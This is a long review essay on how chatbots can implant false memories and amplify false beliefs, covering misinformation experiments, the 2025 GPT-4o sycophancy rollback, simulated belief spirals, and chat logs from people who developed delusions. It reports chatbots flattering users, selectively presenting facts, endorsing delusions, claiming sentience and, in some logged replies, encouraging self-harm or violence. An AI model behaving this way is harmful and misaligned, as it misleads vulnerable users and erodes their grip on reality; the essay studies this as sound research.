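The extra false memories therefore seem to come from the comments and not from talking to a machine. Loftus gives a similar explanation in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them". The comments judged the answer, repeated the false detail, elaborated on it and sometimes mentioned what other witnesses had noticed. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also can't show whether pre-written comments would have worked as well as the language model's, because no group read them.

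The experiment also did not include a human interviewer. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which witnesses formed more false memories when interviewers confirmed details the witnesses had made up. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and misled them about as much as a human did. The MIT Media Lab claims in its overview of the group's research that AI has an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". That goes beyond the evidence, because a human interviewer who gave the same feedback might have distorted memory just as much.

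People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. These two kinds of experience usually go together, and a statistical model can give opposite results for two closely related measures, so the finding needs to be replicated. The number of false memories did not vary significantly with how trustworthy participants thought the AI was.

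### Errors in a discussion and in edited pictures

In the group's second chatbot experiment, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. Some did nothing further, some read an honest or a misleading AI summary, and some discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, each condition had 36 people, and the articles covered an election in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article; ten had, and five were misinformation.

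The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. A blog post about the paper, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the false memories at 2.92 times the control rate. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also raised false memories, but Hedrih reports that the rise was small enough to be due to chance. People who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their correct memories.

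In an example the blog post quotes from the discussion of shoplifting, the chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. Anyone who answers that question is thinking about privacy and has little reason to stop and check the rumour, whereas someone reading a summary with the same error is free to pause over it. But a discussion may take longer than reading a summary, so some of the difference could come from spending more time with the false claims.

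The third experiment used pictures instead of conversation. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images and, after a distraction, either the same images or AI-altered versions. In one edit, AI added soldiers to a scene. People who saw short AI-generated videos made from the edited images had 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as the control group. According to Flam, in *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, the researchers had told participants at the start that they would see AI-made content, so a general warning did not fully protect them.

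Doctored photographs did not raise the rate of false memories in the pooled experiments on childhood memories. But in this experiment, people only had to confuse two versions of a picture they had seen minutes apart, which is probably much easier than coming to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened.

### When nobody tells the chatbot to mislead

Both MIT chatbots misled people because the researchers had told them to. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, though it can still get things wrong or guess. The everyday risk depends on two rates:

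share of users misled = share to whom the chatbot suggests a false detail × share of those who accept it

The robbery experiment measures only how often people accept a false detail, and only when the suggestion is strong and repeated. If a chatbot suggested a false detail about the past to one user in 100, and 26% of those users accepted it because of the chatbot, about one user in 400 would have a new false memory. Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots make such suggestions, so we can't use the 36.4% figure to estimate how common the problem is among people who use chatbots.

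In *Tell Me What I Missed*, a different group (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 without instructing it to mislead people. They showed 28 people a silent 36-second video of a robbery and asked them to write a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot. The other 15 used a version that had instructions from a standard guide to interviewing witnesses and asked open questions about things the witness had already mentioned. An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

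The ordinary chatbot introduced errors. It added sounds to one participant's account of the silent video, and the participant noticed and corrected them. Participants had more trouble with plausible errors, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes, and they tended to blame their own memory when they couldn't tell whether a detail was wrong. One said that some details might have been added, but "I just didn't know how to correct it". The chatbot also made suggestions without being instructed to, asking one participant whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout.

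The two groups' memory scores were almost identical, at 24.2 out of 50. But with so few people, the true difference could be about three points in either direction. No group wrote a statement without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 made anyone's memory worse. It does show that a chatbot can put false details into a witness statement by itself, and that witnesses catch the implausible ones more easily.

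Among people who used the interview version, those who felt they understood the robbery clearly also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.55). This was not true of people who used the ordinary chatbot. In that group, those who felt they understood the robbery clearly tended to think that GPT-4 was accurate (0.66). If a larger study found the same, it would mean that people who talk through an event with an ordinary chatbot are worse at judging how well they remember it than people who use the interview version.

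Even a chatbot that makes no errors can leave people unsure where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people worked on ideas with and without AI, and a week later they confused some of the AI's ideas with their own. The ideas were solutions to practical problems, such as an app for blind commuters, but the same mistake could matter to the woman who asked a chatbot why she felt low. If she forgot that the chatbot was the first to suggest that something had happened at her uncle's house, she might think she had always suspected it.

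The conversations in these experiments were all short and used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which stronger models have since replaced. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make may be more convincing.

### Could a chatbot plant a childhood memory?

The robbery results could overstate or understate the risk for childhood memories. Participants have little reason to defend their memory of a stranger's brown hoodie. People know far more about their own lives and have more at stake, so they might resist a false suggestion about a babysitter more strongly. But they can't replay their childhood, and most remember very little of their first years, which could make them easier to mislead.

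No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot suggest a childhood event to someone. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the closest study, an online survey that did not use AI. Mara Moldoveanu and colleagues asked people which of 20 childhood events they had experienced. A week later, the researchers gave 103 of them a list of four events they had reported and one they had denied, either losing a toy or almost drowning in the ocean. The survey presented the false event as having happened once or repeatedly, and asked people to imagine it vividly and write down what came to mind.

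When the survey suggested a single event, up to 52% of people came to believe they had lost the toy, compared with 10% for the near-drowning. When it suggested that the event had happened repeatedly, the figures were 38.5% and 22.7%. False memories were rarer than false beliefs. Before the imagination exercise, 9% to 16% of each group had a false memory.

These groups had only 22 to 30 people each, so the percentages are very uncertain. Some of the "false" beliefs may have been true, because many children lose a toy and forget about it. Still, the survey had no interviewer and no relative to vouch for the event. If some people can come to believe they nearly drowned after filling out a questionnaire, they could probably come to believe it after a chatbot asked them to imagine the scene. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with a chatbot presenting the list.

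Chatbots with a memory feature could also confirm something a user misremembers. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that refer to past conversations that never took place, to test whether a chatbot answers as if they had or explains that it has no such information. It does not test whether a false confirmation would change what the user remembers.

### The man who remembered a babysitter

In 2025, *Rolling Stone* published an article about people whose partners and relatives had developed strange beliefs while using ChatGPT. One man, according to his former wife, said that AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. According to the blog post *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, the article relied heavily on Reddit posts about loved ones.

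If her account is accurate, at least one person credits a chatbot with recovering a memory and describes that memory as repressed. This does not establish that the chatbot planted it. He may have suspected the babysitter for years, or have named her himself and asked the chatbot what it meant. His wife also described other unusual beliefs he held, so the memory could have been part of a developing delusion. He may also believe that the event happened without remembering it.

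The story can't show that the memory is false either, since someone might have tried to drown him. But adults rarely remember anything from their first two or three years, so his detailed memory from that age is more likely to be something he imagined or heard about later.

Other people describe similar experiences as helpful. *The Day a Robot Helped Me Heal 37 Years of Emotional Pain* recounts a ChatGPT session in which a man comforted his two-year-old self, locked in a closet, and felt a lifelong weight lift. *The Missing Processor* credits long conversations with AI with helping its writer piece together a childhood remembered only in fragments. If the man had always known about the closet, ChatGPT may only have helped him see it differently. But if the scene first came to him during the session, it deserves the same caution as a scene from a therapist's age regression. His relief, though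 real in either case, is not evidence that the event happened.

Chatbot users often have a word-for-word record of the conversation, which therapy patients lacked. The record could show whether the man or the chatbot first mentioned a babysitter, and whether the chatbot asked an open question or told him what must have happened. His parents might know whether he ever had a babysitter, and old messages or diaries might show what he believed before he started using ChatGPT.

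## How a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a false belief

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief just by agreeing with it. If the man who remembered a babysitter trying to drown him had already suspected her for years, a chatbot that only agreed with him could have made him certain. Chatbots probably agree with false beliefs far more often than they introduce false details like those in the robbery experiment, because ordinary chatbots tend to agree with users without any special instructions.

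### Why chatbots agree

One source of sycophancy is training on human ratings. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that raters, like other people, prefer information that supports what they already think and reasoning that leads to a comfortable conclusion. They therefore tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them, regardless of its accuracy, and the chatbot learns to agree more often.

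Ratings are also only a stand-in for what developers want, which is harder to define and slower to measure. A user may like a reply that encourages her to quit her job, even if quitting harms her months later. Training a chatbot to be warm can have a similar side effect. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes.

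Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a chatbot may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. A model that learned to continue text plausibly may also stick to the story the user has begun. They cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. Inside the models, the user's opinion seemed to override facts the models had learned. If several causes operate at once, a developer who fixes only the ratings will probably leave some sycophancy in place.

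Chatbots also agree with users about the users' own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts on average.

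### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, conspicuously sycophantic. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model praised almost any idea a user had, and users reported that it supported delusions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

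None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

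This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't say how much each change contributed. But the episode illustrates why sycophancy is hard to catch. OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready, and measuring approval is unlikely to expose a fault that users like.

### How agreement builds on itself

Suppose the woman who felt low writes that she has sometimes wondered about her uncle, and the chatbot replies that her instinct deserves attention. This makes her a little surer, so she writes that something probably happened at his house. The chatbot supports this stronger claim just as readily. In her third message, she writes as if she knows he did something to her. Her belief can grow this way without any single outrageous reply, because she claims a little more each time and the chatbot agrees.

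Dohnány and colleagues call this process bidirectional belief amplification. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The user notices and values whatever supports her idea, and the chatbot supplies it in fluent, confident language that sounds like an independent opinion. She then expresses her firmer belief in her next message, which shapes the chatbot's reply. This can happen even if the chatbot believes nothing, as long as it adapts its replies to what she writes.

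The conversation history makes up most of that text. After fifty messages about the uncle, it may contain dozens of passages that treat the abuse as real, many written by the chatbot, and a plausible continuation is another such passage. Unlike a friend, who would have his own knowledge of the uncle, the chatbot has only what she has written about him.

A memory feature can carry the false belief into new conversations, but the evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse is mixed. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with and without personal information about the user. This information made the models align more closely with the user emotionally, but whether it made their judgement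 less independent depended on the role they were playing.

To test their account, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. The user began by saying that her coworkers had not invited her to lunch and that it felt intentional. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated how paranoid each message was. Paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's replies (a coefficient of 0.45), and vice versa (0.37).

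Simulated conversations show that paranoia can pass back and forth through text alone, but they are weak evidence about people, since a language model played the user and some of the chatbots had instructions to be paranoid. Dohnány and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to draw firm conclusions from little evidence, and in isolated people, who may spend more time with a chatbot. They also say nobody knows how common such loops are.

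### A user who reasons perfectly

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who makes no errors of reasoning to test whether careful thinkers can also get caught in this loop.

The user starts out undecided about a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In each round, she states a view to the chatbot. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time. The chatbot draws two relevant facts and reports one. She then revises her belief, and the next round begins.

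Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, since even safe vaccines sometimes produce alarming headlines. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this message if the claim is true / chance of this message if the claim is false)

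A message that vaccines are dangerous would have a 60% chance of appearing if they were dangerous and a 40% chance if they were not. Seeing it therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A message that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5, so opposing messages cancel out, and the overall change depends only on how many more messages of one kind the user sees than of the other.

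| Surplus of messages supporting the false claim | Odds | Her confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

A simulated user who starts out completely unsure of a false claim becomes over 99% confident in it after receiving twelve more weak messages for it than against it. If she starts out 1% sure, that difference has to be 23 for her to reach 99%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence within 100 rounds.

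Her arithmetic is correct, but she assumes that the chatbot picks its facts impartially. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever facts best support the view she has just expressed, and in the first version of the model it can also invent them. If it does this in every round, she learns nothing about vaccines from its messages and gets her own opinion back as evidence. In the simulations, half of the users with such a chatbot became at least 99% sure of the false claim, compared with under 1% of those with an impartial one.

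A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinion and so were not self-reinforcing.

### Why true facts can still mislead

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. It would still have two true facts to choose from. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so it reports a fact that supports the false claim in 40% of rounds. An agreeable chatbot whose user has just voiced the false claim can report such a fact whenever at least one of the two supports it:

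1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

The chatbot can therefore support her false view with a true fact in 64% of rounds. In the uncle's case, the woman disliked staying at his house, but her sister, who stayed there just as often, remembers nothing wrong. Both could be true, but a chatbot that mentions only the first gives her a misleading picture.

When the user voices the true view, the agreeable chatbot usually finds a fact to support that view too, and reports one for the false claim only if both facts favour it (0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of rounds). An undecided user voices each view half the time, so she hears support for the false claim in 40% of rounds, the same as with an impartial chatbot. The two chatbots differ once she leans towards one view. When she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, the agreeable chatbot's next message is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it. She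 passes that point once she has heard three more messages for the claim than against it. An impartial chatbot keeps reporting facts against the claim in 60% of rounds, however sure she becomes.

The second remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, and who keeps estimating its sycophancy from its replies. They state only the 50% rate exactly and plot the others on graphs, but the 15% in this table can be calculated from the model's settings.

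| Share of users who spiral | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may flatter her |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Rises with flattery, to 50% when every reply flatters | Much lower; above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies flatter, then declining |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Lower, but above the impartial rate from 10% flattery upwards; about 15% when every reply flatters | Low, but above the impartial rate from 20% flattery upwards |

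Both remedies help a good deal, but neither prevents every spiral. Warned users do best against a chatbot that flatters constantly, because they soon notice the pattern and ignore its replies. A chatbot that flatters about half the time is more dangerous to them because its replies contain enough real information to be worth considering. Flattery that relies on carefully chosen true facts is even harder to detect, and it caused more spirals among warned users than flattery that relied on invented ones. In real cases documented by *The New York Times*, two men came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept going.

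### What the model leaves out

The simulated user's only source of evidence is the chatbot, which greatly affects the result. If she had a sister who offered four equally good facts against the claim, they would cancel four of the chatbot's messages by the same arithmetic. The sister could also offer much stronger evidence, such as having been in the house at the time. Chandra and colleagues regard their perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is fair for people who rely on the chatbot alone, but an ordinary person who also talks to a sceptical sister may do better than this limit.

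The simulated user also continues for a hundred rounds of the same argument, when most people would stop much sooner. She starts with 50% confidence in the claim, but few people would start that high on a claim such as having overturned physics. But she has no emotional stake in the claim and no attachment to the chatbot, both of which could make a real person easier to persuade. The simulated rates therefore can't predict how many chatbot users will become deluded. The model shows that selective agreement is enough to produce a spiral, so a spiral doesn't prove that the person in it reasons badly.

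### Experiments on certainty

Batista and Griffiths proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, a group of rational users will on average get no closer to the truth, though each user will become more confident in their first guess. They tested this with 557 people in a game where an AI showed sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. Players had to guess the rule behind the sets, which was that all the numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and another set like 8, 10, 12 fits that guess too.

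Among people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale because the new sets contradicted their guesses. Among those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without special instructions about which numbers to show, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. People did about as badly with this ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm every guess. The chatbot's agreement raised confidence only slightly, and most of the difference in confidence arose because chatbot users weren't led to doubt their guesses.

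Short conversations with a chatbot that validated people's political views made those views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while conversations with a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, based on three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which validated their views, questioned them or had no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare and used newer models.

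The third experiment tested the effects of facts and flattery separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, and validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat. This fits the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which the choice of facts causes the harm. A developer who removed the compliments but left the selection of facts alone might produce a chatbot that misled people just as much.

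Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one, and were somewhat less willing to repair the relationship. In related experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsing one.

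These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but people often took its replies as approval. Comparing an agreeable chatbot only with a disagreeing one shows the difference between their effects, but not how much either changes what people would otherwise have thought.

### When an agreeable chatbot moderates people

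Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without a chatbot and found the opposite of what most experts expected. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot whose style resembled ChatGPT's.

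The chatbot was sycophantic by every measure in the study. About 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings and narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made forecasts beforehand, 82% expected the gap to widen. A second version, instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, narrowed the gap less but didn't widen it.

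Most likely, people learned something from the other 38%. Someone who leans towards an option has usually thought of the main reasons for it, so even a few good objections may influence her more than a longer list of reasons she already had. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. Their confidence rose too, so greater confidence after talking to a chatbot in the other experiments does not necessarily mean that people were misled.

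This is the strongest evidence that ordinary sycophancy does little harm to everyday decisions, but it applies less well to delusions. A chatbot can provide useful information about tax and investment that most people lack, but it has no information about what happened at the uncle's house. If the user supplies all the facts, the chatbot may have no objections. Three minutes is also too short for a loop to develop.

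Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a longer experiment for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one, and their certainty did not rise over the three weeks. If agreement alone reliably caused spirals, their certainty should have risen somewhat. But the researchers cleared the history after every conversation, which removed one of the main things that Dohnány and colleagues think sustain the loop.

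Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The effects are small, but friends and family are the people who would usually tell someone that a belief is wrong.

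### Trust in a chatbot that agrees

People can recognise a sycophantic chatbot when researchers ask them to look for one. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots far higher for sycophancy than milder ones. But people don't seem to conclude that a sycophantic chatbot's advice is biased. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Fortune (2026) reports that people in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the endorsing and disapproving replies about equally objective. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

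The evidence is mixed on whether people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an objective chatbot less than an ordinary one, but trusted sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people like, in which case companies have little commercial reason to add flattery but may lose users by removing it.

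Cheng and colleagues showed participants identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but replies that endorsed their actions were just as effective at convincing them that they were in the right.

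## What happened in conversations that ended in delusions

The best evidence of how delusional spirals unfold comes from the chat logs of people who have been through one. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person's log makes up almost a third of the messages, and five people gave only a single conversation each.

### Whose conversations they were

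Moore and colleagues found some participants through an online survey, which they advertised on social media and by word of mouth between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out chat logs that showed no sign of delusions.

The logs are therefore useful for seeing what happens in a spiral, but not for estimating how often chatbot use leads to one. They also include no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may praise them just as much.

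Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved discussions of whether AI is sentient. One person came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes similar themes in a review of 17 reported cases by researchers at King's College London and their colleagues. People in these cases believed they had learned the true nature of reality, thought the AI was sentient or divine, or became attached to it. The two groups may overlap, since some of the 19 people had also told their stories to the press.

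### What the messages contained

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings". They couldn't label almost 400,000 messages by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message, along with the three before it, and score how well each code fitted. To check the labels, three people judged 20 messages for each code, half of which Gemini had marked as fitting. Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement (kappa) was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the people themselves.

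These averages combine codes with very different results. The table gives the share of a participant's messages that had each code, averaged across participants so that the longest log doesn't dominate. The last column shows how many of Gemini's marks in the check most of the human judges agreed with.

| Code | Average share of messages | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
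| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% of user messages | 7 of 12 |
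| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, because people rejected most of the examples they checked. Chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users expressed them, but chatbot messages tend to be longer, so each one has more chances to contain something delusional.

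Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 70% in another. Both figures are high, but the category is broad and includes restating what the user has said, which a good therapist also does. While reading the conversations, the researchers noticed a more worrying pattern. The chatbot would rephrase a user's idea, extend it into a bigger claim, and then tell the user that the idea was unique and had enormous implications.

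### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about harming other people. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

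Replies to violent thoughts were worse, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. It encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases according to the paper's chart, but 17% according to its text. In one conversation, a man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it afterwards.

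In the logs, chatbots sometimes gave dangerous replies to people in crisis, but how often they did so is much less certain. The researchers checked all the users' messages by hand but only a sample of the chatbots' replies. People confirmed only three of the ten replies that Gemini had marked as encouraging violence, and three of the ten it had marked as encouraging self-harm. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the rates may mostly reflect a few people.

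### Attachment, claims of sentience and long conversations

Every participant expressed friendship or romantic interest towards a chatbot, and 15 of them expressed romantic interest at least five times. The chatbots usually reciprocated. After a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These two responses plausibly go together because expressing love implies being able to feel it.

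After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and be more likely to fall in love. The analysis allowed for each message's position in the conversation, but not for who wrote it. A few romantically inclined people who always talk for hours could therefore produce much of the correlation. A company could test whether affection keeps people talking by making the chatbot less affectionate for a random group of ordinary users and comparing the length of their conversations with those of other users.

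Whether affection lengthens conversations and makes delusions more likely matters most for companion chatbots. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or friendly attachment or misrepresent their sentience, but companion chatbots are designed to be affectionate, so any risk from affection would come from their main feature. The logs are only indirect evidence about companion chatbots, because most of the messages whose model is known came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character, so knowing from the start that a companion character is invented may not always protect users.

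### What keeps a spiral going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to ask whether users were leading the chatbots or the reverse. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. Each earlier message gives a push that fades with every turn:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + the sum of (strength × what remains of earlier pushes)

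The model estimates how strong each of four kinds of influence is and how quickly it fades. The half-life is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the influence falls to half its initial strength.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on the user's own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
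| Chatbot on the chatbot's own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect, but most of its influence on the chatbot was gone after a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest overall effect was that of the chatbot's replies on its own later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which is unsurprising because its earlier replies stay in the conversation history. This suggests that stopping a chatbot from copying the user's latest claim would solve only part of the problem.

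When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, its predictions became clearly worse. They take this as support for a two-way loop, though not as proof that chatbots cause delusions. For example, a man might become more delusional over a sleepless night. Because the chatbot picks up each new idea quickly, its messages would predict his later ones even if they had no effect on him. Gemini also saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so it may have carried a judgement over from one message to the next and made the connection look stronger than it was.

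### The woman who looked for her brother

Reports of individual cases can include details that chat logs leave out, such as drugs, sleep and what happened afterwards. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It is probably the first such case from clinical practice to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they function. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but she had never been psychotic or manic.

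One woman first used GPT-4o after a shift that left her with what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock information.

ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced that she could reach him, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

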